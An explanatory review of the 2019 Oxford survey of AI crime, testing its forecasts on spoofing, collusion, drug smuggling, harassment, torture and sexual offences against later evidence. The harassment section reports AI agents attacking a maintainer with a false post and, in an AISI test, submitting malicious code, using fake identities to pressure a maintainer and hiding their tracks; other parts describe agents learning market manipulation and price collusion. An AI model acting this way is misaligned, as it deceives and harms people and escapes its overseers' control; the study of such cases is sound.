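# Thomas C. King's survey of crimes open to AI: markets, drugs, offences against persons, fraud and forgery

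## The 2019 survey and how it chose its crime areas

AI crime is conduct punishable under criminal law in which artificial intelligence is an essential factor. Examples would include a trading program that misleads a market and a program that writes fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient. The term comes from a literature review by University of Oxford researchers Thomas C. King, Nikita Aggarwal, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) credits them with introducing it. Before their review, scholars in law, computer science, psychology and robotics had written separately about parts of the subject.

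King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, asked which threats from AI crime are both plausible and fundamentally new, and what remedies exist. King is the first of the four authors, who argue jointly throughout. They circulated a working paper in 2018 and submitted the manuscript to the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* that April. The journal published the article online on 14 February 2019 and in print in its February 2020 issue, so some later writers, including Campedelli, date it to 2020.

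### What counts as AI crime

King and his co-authors used English criminal law to define "crime" because they wanted one concrete legal system to work with, and they expected their conclusions to apply to others. They took their definition of "artificial intelligence" from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, the founding document of the field. The proposal's aim was a machine whose behaviour people would call intelligent if a human behaved that way. A program can meet this definition through its behaviour alone, without understanding anything.

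The survey's choice of crime areas depends mainly on the word "essential", which King and colleagues chose over "necessary". They explained the difference with a trip from Paris to Rome, where transport is essential although a determined traveller could walk. AI is essential to a crime if the crime would probably not have happened without it. AI need not be enough on its own, since most crimes also take other tools and other steps. This standard is awkward to apply to fraud. Swindlers wrote persuasive letters long before computers, so AI often just makes fraud cheaper and more widespread, and reasonable people can disagree about whether the same crime would have happened anyway.

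Two kinds of program recur in the survey. An artificial agent is software or a machine that acts on its own and can learn, such as a trading program, a bot or an autonomous vehicle. A social bot is a program that runs a social media or chat account and passes for a person. Social bots appear in all five crime areas the survey discusses, which suggests that academics were worried about them in 2017.

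### The search

In October 2017, King and his co-authors ran a general search for AI and crime in five databases: Google Scholar, PhilPapers, Scopus, SSRN and Web of Science. They found many papers on how AI could help prevent crime or enforce the law, but few on how AI could take part in an offence. So they turned to *Archbold*, the core reference book for criminal lawyers in the United Kingdom. It gives each area of crime its own chapter, and they ran a separate search for each area.

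In each of these searches, a paper had to match the crime area or a synonym for it, the word "Ethics", and a technical term. The technical term could be "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "AI ethics", or any word that starts with "robot" or ends in "bot". The authors kept only the first 50 results from each Google Scholar search.

The searches found material on five areas of crime. The table gives the number of results for each area and the general threats that King and his co-authors later linked to it. Searches of SSRN and PhilPapers found nothing for any of the five.

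| Crime area | Google Scholar | Scopus | Web of Science | General threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, financial markets and insolvency | 50 | 0 | 7 | Emergence, liability, monitoring |
| Harmful or dangerous drugs | 50 | 20 | 1 | Monitoring, psychology |
| Offences against the person | 50 | 0 | 4 | Emergence, liability |
| Sexual offences | 50 | 1 | 1 | Psychology |
| Theft and fraud, and forgery and personation (impersonation) | 50 | 5 | 1 | Monitoring |

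Nine areas returned "no significant results": money laundering, conspiracy, criminal damage, motor vehicle offences, firearms and other weapons, crimes against the Crown or the government, and offences against public order, public morals and public justice. The authors give no counts for these nine and do not explain what would have made a result significant.

The five searches produced 290 results, including duplicates. Google Scholar supplied 250 of them because every search there reached the limit of 50, so its counts don't show whether scholars had written more about drugs than about sexual offences. The other four databases contributed 40 results between them, half of which were Scopus results on drugs. The requirement that results include the word "Ethics" may partly explain why there were so few. In the general search, which did not have this requirement, PhilPapers had returned 27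 papers and SSRN 26.

King and his co-authors then filtered what they had found. Their plausibility test required that a crime had already happened or was likely with existing technology, and their uniqueness test required that AI be essential to it. They also required that domestic law treat the act as a crime, which excluded war crimes and other international offences. They went through the remaining papers passage by passage, noting the crime area, the threat and any proposed remedy, then searched by hand for further papers that supported or contradicted the first batch. They do not report how many papers passed the filters or which references came from the manual search, so nobody could repeat the review exactly.

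### Emergence, liability, monitoring and psychology

Besides the crime areas, King and colleagues describe four general threats that can arise in several of them.

Emergence is behaviour that an artificial agent develops in use and that its maker did not design. Sometimes the maker wants it, as when engineers build swarms of simple robots that work out how to gather waste into clusters. In other cases the maker would strongly object, such as if trading programs began to collude without being told to.

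Liability is the worry that criminal law will have trouble finding anyone to hold responsible. Most serious offences require both an *actus reus*, which is a voluntary criminal act or omission, and a *mens rea*, which is a guilty state of mind. For some offences the guilty state of mind is intention, and for others it is knowledge of what will or could happen. Suppose a man sets up a social bot to torment a former colleague and lets it choose what to send and when. The man has the guilty mind, but the bot sends the messages. McAllister, a legal scholar quoted in the survey, wrote that autonomous robots can "splinter a criminal act" in this way.

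That example is not very hard, because a court can treat the bot as the man's instrument. Cases are harder when no human has the guilty mind. A firm might tell a trading program only to make money, and the program might learn to place deceptive orders, as one did in a simulated market. The firm neither intended the offence nor knew of it, and a machine has no intentions that the law recognises. People also have a perverse incentive not to find out what their system is doing. In written evidence that the survey cites, Williams told a House of Lords committee that the less people know about this, the more easily they can deny liability.

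*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the problem to AI agents that hire people through labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. In one of its scenarios, a user sets a lawful goal and the agent exceeds its instructions and commits a crime. The act may then involve a user with innocent aims, a program without a mind in the legal sense, and a hired worker who carries it out. The paper proposes holding users and workers responsible through intent, recklessness or strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. King and colleagues had already recorded the main objection to strict liability, which is that the guilty mind is a large part of what entitles the criminal law to condemn anyone, and that difficulty in proving it is a poor reason to drop the requirement. In *Asking “Whodunnit?” in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2019) insisted that responsibility must stay with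 the humans who design, develop and deploy the technology, though he left open where it begins and ends.

Monitoring covers the practical difficulty of catching an offence. An agent that acts independently is harder to trace to the person behind it. It may also act too fast, or in too complicated a way, for the people who check compliance to follow. Social bots give the attacker an advantage because running another bot costs far less than paying someone to examine it. Platforms can train software to spot bots, but only using the bots they already know about, which may be the less sophisticated ones. An offence can also cross from one system to another, such as from a social network to a stock market, while each supervisor watches only one of them.

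The survey uses "psychology" for the threat that AI will affect a person's state of mind in a way that causes a crime or makes one easier. Victims may trust a program, tell it things, and become easier to manipulate. Joseph Weizenbaum saw people confide in a simple conversational program decades ago. Humanlike machines could also make sexual or violent offences seem normal to offenders, though this second idea "remains a speculation", according to the survey.

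That admission is hard to reconcile with their own filter, because it covers the main concern behind the only threat they attach to sexual offences. They evidently included sexual offences because they had said they would in places discuss areas "still clouded by uncertainty". For theft and fraud, by contrast, they list only monitoring, although their account of such frauds begins with bots that win the victim's trust, which is psychology by their own definition. They do warn in a footnote that a concern missing from the literature may still belong to the subject. It is safer to read the right-hand column of the table as a record of what their sources discussed than as an analysis of the crimes.

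### What the survey can and cannot show

The method maps what academics with an interest in ethics had published by October 2017. King and his co-authors barely looked at what offenders had done by then, though they did search three darkweb markets for the phrase "Artificial Intelligence". They found nothing, but cautioned that AI services might exist under other names or on more specialised markets.

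*Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime*, a review of another new technology, compared the published research with the judgement of a panel of experts. Researchers had written most about Ponzi schemes and scams built on the launch of new coins, but the experts thought neither especially profitable or feasible. The experts did rate ransomware as profitable, whereas earlier academic work had found that it was not. The review suggests that some of that academic work may be out of date. AI crime may not follow the same pattern, but it would be rash to assume that the five areas are the most dangerous or that the nine empty ones are safe.

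King and his co-authors call homicide and terrorism "notably absent" from the literature and say both demand attention, given weaponised drones and self-driving vehicles. The evidence for a gap is stronger for homicide, because their search terms for offences against the person included "homicide", "murder" and "manslaughter", while "terrorism" is not among any of the search terms they published.

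The legal filter has its own drawback. *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* describes the legal definition of crime as retrospective, since lawmakers criminalise an act only once it is known and prevalent. A search organised by the chapters of a practitioners' handbook will find new ways to commit old offences but will tend to miss harms that no chapter covers yet. The paper still uses the legal definition in order to be useful to the police, and the Oxford authors could defend their choice on the same grounds.

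King and his co-authors defended their approach by saying they wanted to include only realistic concerns. Writing about AI and crime can easily become fanciful, so it was reasonable to exclude anything without scientific or empirical support. They also presented the review as a beginning, meant "to spark further research", and acknowledged its weaknesses. Only one paper dealt with AI in interrogation, market manipulation emerging from artificial agents had appeared only in simulations, and manipulation of victims by bots seemed plausible but lacked real-world evidence. The survey is a good list of hypotheses to check, but it offers no basis for estimating how common any of these crimes was.

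It is also tied to its date, because "existing technology" meant the technology of 2017 and 2018. King and his co-authors could then write that no social media bot was able to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to be mistaken for a human. Campedelli notes that the early work on AI as a criminal tool came before generative AI, the general-purpose systems that now write, speak and plan.

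Later surveys mostly sort the field by the part AI plays rather than by offence. Hayward and Maas (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and crime*, distinguish crimes with AI, against AI and by AI. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, uses a similar scheme and adds a class for illegal content. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2022), an overview that shares its main title with the Oxford paper, separates abuse of AI systems from malicious use of them. Campedelli, writing about groups of interacting agents, distinguishes those that people build to commit crime from those that come to commit it without anyone planning it.

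### A scale for the forecasts

Sorting by offence is useful in hindsight because it produces forecasts specific enough to check. Each forecast can have one of four outcomes.

- Documented with AI essential: the crime has happened, and probably would not have happened without AI.
- Documented with AI replaceable: the crime has happened and AI played a part, but the offender could have managed by other means.
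- Shown only in experiments: researchers have made it work in a simulation or a trial, and no criminal case is known.
- Not found: neither a case nor a working experiment has come to light.

The first two outcomes depend on the survey's own test of what is essential, which is open to argument. When the paper appeared, both of its opening examples, the simulated market and an automated phishing experiment, belonged under "shown only in experiments". "Not found" is the weakest of the four outcomes because, as Maras points out, there is no standardised worldwide collection of data on AI crime. What is known comes from criminal cases, government press releases and the news.

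## Market manipulation, price fixing and drug trafficking

### Spoofing

Spoofing means placing market orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Someone who wants to buy cheaply might place a large sell order, wait for others to lower their prices, then cancel it and buy. King and colleagues wrote that an artificial agent can learn to do this without being taught. They described an agent in a simulated market that tried different actions, happened to place false orders, and kept placing them because they were profitable, but the simulation they cite does not show this.

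*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who deals in two kinds of futures contract while prices are rising. Each square of a small grid stands for a portfolio, and the trader moves between squares by buying or selling a contract. The goal is the square with the most contracts. One square is blocked because too few people are trading the contract the trader needs there. An honest trader has to go around it, but a manipulative trader can also use a spoofing version of each buy or sell move, which shifts the obstacle out of the way. From the square beside the obstacle, the trader can reach the goal in two moves by spoofing or four by trading honestly.

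Most moves carry a penalty of 1, so the shorter route is better. Spoofing was among the best actions in most squares, usually tied with an honest one. The researchers then added a fine by raising the penalty for manipulative moves to 4.53, and only honest moves remained optimal. Making spoofing unreliable worked less well, since it was still optimal in some squares even when it shifted the obstacle only one time in ten.

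Martínez-Miranda and his co-authors supplied the manipulative moves in advance. They solved the model by value iteration, which uses the full rules to calculate what each square is worth, so no agent discovered the manipulation by trial and error. They explain that they chose this grid because manipulation might not be optimal in another one. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, write that the conference version, which Martínez Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2016) published a year later, also assumes the manipulation and that the agent does not learn it.

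The 2015 paper also reports a separate exercise using past values of two American share indexes over 92-day periods. Average profits were 5.83% for buying and holding, 6.85% for honest trading and 7.68% for spoofing. Spoofing's lead of 0.83 percentage points over honest trading is small compared with a standard deviation of about six.

Later experiments come closer to what the survey described. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) tested a program that could only buy one share, sell one share or wait. It was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most profitable of many random plans, mixes and alters them, and repeats. After 15 million simulated runs, the winning plan bought heavily at the start, which drew in simulated traders who follow trends, and sold after they had pushed the price higher still. When Mizuta replayed fixed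 prices that the program's trades could not move, the program found only the ordinary strategy of buying when prices were low. But every run used the same simulated traders making the same random choices, so the winning plan was in effect fitted to one market. Mizuta also carried out the full experiment only once.

Tsaknaki and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. In their simulated market, a trade's effect on the price grows much more slowly than its size, so twenty purchases of one share each raise the price about fifteen times as much as a single sale of twenty shares lowers it. Their program learned to manipulate the price by buying in small steps and selling everything at the end. The highest of their three volatility levels was the most realistic, because they set it using Microsoft's share price. At that level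 no method made a reliable profit, even one that was given the exact rules of the market. At the middle level the program did profit, and it beat a conventional method that was given the form of the model but had to estimate its numbers. At the lowest level the program still made money, but the conventional method did better when it had 5,000 past trades to work from.

Neither of these programs was spoofing, since all their orders were real. The closest match to the survey's forecast is *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022). Byrd's simulated trader could buy, sell, bid slightly below the current price, cancel or refresh its bids, or wait, and its only goal was profit. It learned that spoofing was the most profitable strategy. Byrd had designed the actions so that both spoofing and honest trading could be profitable, but the agent had to work out the sequence itself.

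It is unclear whether such an agent would be committing a crime. As Byrd points out, American law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before it is filled, and under the American derivatives regulator's guidance, reckless trading does not count. A firm whose program learned to spoof by accident might therefore have broken no law. The survey's example would then fail the survey's own requirement that the act be criminal. People do spoof on purpose, and the regulator brought and settled 16 cases in 2020. Only experiments have shown software learning to spoof by itself.

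### Pump-and-dump schemes

A pump-and-dump scheme involves buying a cheap stock, driving up its price with false promotion, and selling before it falls. King and colleagues described a network of social bots that spread disinformation about a barely traded company, whose shares rose from under $0.10 to over $20 within weeks. They doubted that such spam would sway most human traders. They thought the danger was that trading programs scan social media for signs of optimism and buy automatically.

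The figures match the surge in shares of Cynk Technology in 2014. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's account of that scheme focuses on nominees and straw shareholders, people who held positions or stock on paper for somebody else. With this arrangement, one person can secretly control nearly all of a company's shares, so that even a little buying can raise the price. Bots may have helped to spread the story, but the fraud did not depend on them, so the case is weak evidence that AI was essential.

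Cryptocurrency offers clearer cases of bots in market manipulation. In 2024 US prosecutors brought charges over wash trading by the firms Gotbit, CLS Global and MyTrade. Wash trading means buying and selling the same asset between accounts the trader controls, to make it look popular. The firms used bots because faking a busy market takes many trades. People chose the deception and set the bots to carry it out, so a guilty mind was easy to find. Ordinary scripts can make these trades without machine learning.

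The survey also repeated a more ambitious forecast, that a trading agent with access to social media might devise a pump-and-dump scheme on its own. Byrd (2025) tested something close to this in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*. A reinforcement-learning trader chose how many shares to buy or sell and set the tone of a social media post, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A language model wrote the post, and a second trader read the posts and traded on their tone. The first trader's only objective was to maximise its reward.

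The trader's average daily profit across nine securities rose by about half, from roughly $533 to $803, when its posts were switched on. The intended victim, a trader that read the posts, lost 14% more than before, but that was only about $2 a day, so very little of the extra profit can have come directly from it. Results also varied by well over $1,000 for most of the securities, and profits fell for two of the nine. The experiment makes the forecast plausible, but Byrd had programmed the victim to treat the posts as true, and it could not learn to ignore them.

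Market manipulation with bots has been documented, but the AI in those cases was replaceable. Only experiments have shown an agent devising a pump-and-dump scheme by itself, and the evidence for this is thinner than for spoofing.

### Price fixing

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. King and colleagues took their account of how software could do this from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke.

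*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) sets out a standard model of a market in which two sellers each pay $1 per unit for a product and share 100 potential customers. Each seller earns about $22 per period at the competitive price of about $1.47, and $34 at the monopoly price of about $1.93. If both charge $1.93 and one cuts its price to $1.65, it takes customers from the other and earns about $41 per period until the other reacts. If the rival's software matches the cut at once, the seller that cut its price earns only $29, so a seller that expects this has no reason to cut.

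Instant matching explains why a high price might last, but not how two programs would reach one. Ezrachi and Stucke suggested they would do so by trial and error. Economists have since shown that simple learning programs can do this in simulated markets, and recent work tests language models. Garra summarises an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which pairs of GPT-4 agents, told only to maximise long-run profit, settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. In Garra's replication with DeepSeek-V3.1, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price with one set of instructions, and 29% did with another that mentioned the benefits of undercutting. Very few reached the monopoly price.

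High prices alone do not prove collusion, since an agent may just price badly. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, therefore tested whether sellers punish a rival's price cut. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to lower its price, and compared the rival's response with its behaviour in the original. A seller that maximizes only its current profit will also partly match a price cut, so they counted only larger responses as punishment.

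Tran and Yu prompted nine language models to set prices, and only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched a 10% cut in full, yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu also trained small models against different rivals. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but never punished a cut. Some of the models trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts. When the models that never punished and the models that matched cuts each played against their own copies, both kinds charged about twice their cost and earned almost the same profit, so an investigator looking only at prices could not have told which kind would punish a cut.

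Customers pay the same high price however pricing programs arrive at it, and economists disagree about how much the mechanism matters. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically that learning programs can settle on high prices without any punishment, so a test that looks for punishment would miss these cases. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that regulators should measure prices, because high prices harm consumers and nobody can see how a language model reaches its decisions. The harm to consumers is a good reason to worry about high prices, but it is not enough for a criminal conviction.

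Keppo and his co-authors also found that collusion weakens when sellers differ. Two similar, patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one agent optimized only for the short term, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. It was between 2% and 8% when a language model was paired with a simpler learning program. But pairing a larger language model with a smaller one barely reduced the markup, to 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one. The effect nearly disappeared with five sellers.

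Evidence from real markets is consistent with this. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that margins rose only after both rivals had adopted the software. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other, but it does not establish how they did so. Competitors that use the same supplier's product are also in a different position from those whose programs learn separately.

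The law treats these two situations differently. *Learning to Charge More* observes that the algorithmic pricing cases in American courts so far all fit a model based on agreement. The best known concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's civil case targeted competitors' sharing of information through the software, and in November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would limit the use of landlords' private data. New York and California passed laws on shared pricing software the same autumn. None of this requires the software to have learned anything, because a human consultant could collect the same data and give the same advice.

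There has also been at least one criminal case, in 2015, when the Justice Department prosecuted David Topkins, an online poster seller, for agreeing on prices with competitors and using pricing software to carry out the agreement. This kind of price fixing is documented, but the AI was replaceable. There is strong experimental evidence that programs can learn separately to keep prices high, and the German evidence is suggestive, but without an agreement there is probably no crime to document. On the outcome scale, that forecast has been shown only in experiments.

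### Drug trafficking

King and colleagues' main concern about drugs was smuggling by uncrewed submarine. Police who catch a crewed vessel also catch witnesses, who may lead them to the organisers. The survey cites more than 500 successful criminal cases in Tampa, Florida, against smugglers who used crewed submarines between 2000 and 2016, with an average sentence of ten years. If an uncrewed vessel steers itself, and its software and parts cannot be traced to a buyer, investigators may have no link to the smuggler.

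The Tampa cases show why smugglers would want such a vessel, but not that they have one. For evidence that they do, the survey cites a 2010 paper by Sharkey and colleagues for the claim that American authorities had already seized remote-controlled submarines carrying cocaine. Even if this is right, those submarines were not autonomous. A person steered them by a signal, which is the kind of link that AI was expected to remove, according to the survey.

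More recent seizures raise the same problem. In July 2022 Spanish police announced that they had seized remote-controlled underwater drones built to carry drugs. In July 2025 the Colombian navy seized an uncrewed vessel with a satellite internet antenna and no drugs aboard. The antenna suggests that someone meant to control the vessel from shore, although the vessel may also have had an autopilot. A vessel that follows a preset course by satellite navigation would need no human at the controls, but it would not need to learn either, so it would barely qualify as an artificial agent in the survey's sense.

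The survey's other concern was drug sales. It quotes Kerr and Bornfreund, who asked whether bots posing as friends could start conversations with huge numbers of people and offer drugs to children. Their question was not based on any case or experiment. The survey also cites a study that used machine learning to detect illegal opioid advertisements on Twitter. That study is evidence that AI can help the police, but it does not show that bots were selling the drugs.

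Televend, a market that ran on the messaging service Telegram around 2020, automated drug sales by letting customers order from shop bots. The bots mostly took orders rather than posing as friends, since the customers had come looking for drugs and knew they were dealing with a program.

Both forms of drug trafficking are best classed as documented with AI replaceable. This classification is less certain for smuggling because it depends on the seizures that Sharkey and colleagues reported. Untraceable self-steering submarines and bots that persuade teenagers to buy drugs are still conjecture.

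## Harassment, torture and sexual offences

Offences against the person range from murder to human trafficking, but King and his co-authors found literature on only harassment and torture.

### Harassment

King and colleagues describe harassment as intentional, repeated behaviour that alarms or distresses someone, and English case law requires at least two incidents against the same person. A bot can repeat an act with almost no effort. Social bots can harass a victim directly by sending hateful messages. They can also do it indirectly, by liking and reposting other people's attacks or skewing a poll, so that the victim seems to face widespread hostility. Indirect harassment is hard for criminal law to address because a single "like" is trivial and the posts it promotes may be lawful opinion. King and colleagues accept that courts would have to separate harassment from free speech, and that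 some of this behaviour would break social rules but not legal ones. Neither form needs much AI, since a simple script can also like and repost.

Attackers can also corrupt someone else's bot. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post abuse, including what the survey calls "obscene and inflammatory tweets" directed at a feminist activist, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Tay also repeated users' words on request, so some of its offensive posts involved no learning.

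It is hard to say who intended the abuse of the activist. Microsoft wanted a friendly chatbot, although critics derided its decision to release one on a platform known for harassment. The users who fed Tay insults wanted it to be offensive, but they may not have known whom it would insult next. Intent would be clear if a user had told Tay to insult a particular woman, but if the abuse emerged from thousands of conversations, perhaps nobody both intended and caused it. According to the survey, people will probably keep disagreeing about such cases as long as the offence depends strictly on intention. English law is a little more flexible, because the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 also covers people who ought to know that their conduct amounts to harassment.

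In the clearest criminal case since then, a human intended the harm. In July 2025 a federal judge in Boston sentenced a Massachusetts man to nine years in prison for cyberstalking and possessing child abuse images. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts reported in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* that he had targeted more than a dozen women he knew, using over 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms. He programmed at least three chatbots with one victim's name, picture and personal details. The chatbots held sexual conversations with strangers and told them how to find her.

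The survey had not described this method. The bots it covers either attack the victim or amplify other people's attacks, whereas these chatbots impersonated the victim so that strangers would harass them. But the man did not need AI to do this. The campaign began as early as 2008, long before such chatbots were available, and he got a similar result with another victim by using a false online profile and her home address.

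Intent is much less clear in an incident from February 2026, which Shambaugh describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs, whose rules require a human who understands the code to take part in any submission. After he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, the agent looked up his past work and personal information. It then published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and contained some false details. It published a second post about the dispute and later an apology.

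The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. The operator called the project a social experiment and said they typically answered the agent's reports of comments with "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined the agent's personality had instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be unpleasant, but none to attack anyone. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. The agent researched and wrote long posts too fast for a person working by hand, which supports the first possibility. But nobody can verify the operator's account, and the only available activity logs cover the agent's actions on GitHub, the site where it submitted its code.

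If the operator told the truth, nobody intended the attack. The case also shows the incentive Williams warned about, since an operator who tells an agent not to ask can later say he did not know. It is doubtful whether the posts were criminal. There were two, but Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post and called the attack ineffectual.

In July 2026 an agent pressured another software maintainer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. They ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43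 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

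No human intended this. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but had not forbidden deception either. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits, but it also misbehaved when the instructions were correct.

Follow-up research by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, bears on the question of a guilty mind. The researchers replayed the test in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Such conduct would count heavily against a person in court, but a model's answer to a question is not knowledge in the legal sense, and no human knew about the attack when it happened. The researchers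 found similar results in models from other companies.

The fake accounts resemble the survey's indirect harassment because they made one agent look like several people. But their purpose was to get code approved, so a prosecutor would probably consider computer misuse first.

There are documented cases of people using bots to harass others, but they could have done so without AI. Criminal harassment that an agent begins without any human intending it has been shown only in experiments, and even the AISI test is an imperfect example. The attack on Shambaugh would be a real-world case if the operator's account is true and a court considered the posts criminal.

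### Violence

The survey found nothing on AI and homicide, but people have since gone to court over violence involving chatbots. In December 2025 the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued the company that October, after Florida did so in June. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

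These are allegations in civil cases, so a ruling against OpenAI would not by itself establish a crime. The courts may still have to consider whether the violence would have happened without the chatbot, which is close to the survey's test of whether AI was essential.

### Torture

In English law, torture is an offence by a public official, or someone acting as one, who intentionally inflicts severe pain or suffering in the course of official duties. The survey's case for AI torture comes almost entirely from McAllister (2017), in *Stranger Than Science Fiction*, an article that its author wrote as a law student. The argument has four premises:

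- A prisoner knows that a machine feels no empathy and will not stop out of mercy, so its presence alone may frighten the prisoner into talking.
- The official who deploys the machine can stay emotionally detached from the suffering.
- The official is also physically detached, and so may not carry out the criminal act as the law now defines it.
- Responsibility is unclear because the operator, the developers and the lawmakers who allowed the machine all played a part.

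If all four are true, torture becomes more tempting and harder to punish. McAllister therefore proposed adding an explicit ban on torture by autonomous devices to the United Nations Convention against Torture.

The third premise is weaker than it looks because the Convention already covers pain inflicted at the instigation of an official, or with an official's consent or acquiescence. An official who orders a machine to hurt a prisoner therefore gains little legal protection by being absent. The difficult case is a machine that learns to torture when its operators only asked it to get answers. King and colleagues considered this possible if developers gave an interrogation machine the ability to plan and act on its own.

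The survey had little evidence that anyone would build an AI interrogator. McAllister assumed that autonomous systems were inevitable, declined to examine arguments that they were impossible, and acknowledged that no truly autonomous system existed yet. His article is an odd basis for a survey that claimed to exclude implausible threats. The survey also cites the military law scholar Gary Solis as saying that many people consider a ban "unsustainable or impractical". McAllister's article contains almost the same sentence, with Solis in the footnote, but it refers to a ban on developing autonomous systems in general rather than on AI interrogation.

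The survey's only hardware example was a prototype robotic border guard that tried to detect lies. Perez-Sales, in *Coercion without contact*, a 2026 editorial in the journal *Torture*, mentions border tests of one such system, AVATAR. The editorial also describes software that recommends interrogation schedules and the order of questions to maximize psychological pressure on a prisoner. This software is closer to what McAllister feared than a border kiosk is, but a human interrogator would still act on the recommendations. Perez-Sales also warns that these systems' laboratory accuracy does not reliably carry over to real interrogations, so a false positive could expose an innocent person to more pressure.

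No case of torture by an autonomous interrogator has been found. This finding is especially tentative because governments that used such a machine would have strong reasons to hide it.

### Sexual offences

The survey's chapter on sexual offences covers rape, sexual assault and sexual activity with a minor. Rape and sexual assault require that the victim did not consent and that the offender had no reasonable belief in consent. A machine cannot be the victim of either, so researchers have asked whether using one makes a person more likely to offend against people.

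One version of this desensitisation hypothesis concerns chatbots. De Angeli, cited in the survey, pointed out that abusive and sexual conversations were common when people talked to chatbots anonymously. The other version concerns sex robots, which the philosopher John Danaher defined as humanoid machines that can move and have some degree of AI. He described robots designed to simulate sexual offences, though King and colleagues found no evidence that anyone was selling them.

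Danaher thought sex robots might increase sexual offending, reduce it or make no difference. One argument for an increase is that if extreme pornography encourages sexual offences, a robot that simulates a lack of consent should do so at least as much. Against this, the survey cites Ferguson and Hartley, who concluded that researchers should discard the idea that pornography contributes to sexual assault. Their 2009 paper was an ordinary review of experiments, correlations and crime rates, although the survey calls their work a "meta–meta-study".

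Even if Ferguson and Hartley were right, their conclusion would remove only one reason to expect harm from robots. A machine that responds to its user could have effects that a film does not. That difference also weakens any claim that robots would be therapeutic, a possibility the survey mentions. King and his co-authors fairly left the whole subject as "an open question", and the forecast is rated "not found" on the outcome scale.

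The sexual offences that AI has clearly made easier involve images. King and his co-authors foresaw part of this but classed it as harassment. They described software that trains a neural network on videos of one person, then puts that person's face on someone else's body in another video. Citing the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, they noted that many of these videos were pornographic and that people might use them to harass victims. Their search for sexual offences used only "rape" and "sexual assault" as synonyms, so it was poorly suited to finding work on images. The chapter does not mention AI-generated images of child abuse.

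In *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts alleged that the Massachusetts cyberstalker used generative AI to make pornographic images of his victims. The office later described thousands of images, some AI-generated and some edited by conventional means. He posted them with the women's names and addresses, and strangers then threatened to send the images to the victims' families and colleagues unless the women produced real ones.

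In October 2024 a British judge sentenced a man to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI software to turn ordinary photographs of children into child abuse images, some of which he sold. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The charity counts only what it finds, but better detection is unlikely to explain an increase of that size.

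People no longer need specialist software to make sexual images of someone they know. In January 2026 users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. They could do this by replying to a photograph with a short request, and the results were public. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X that month.

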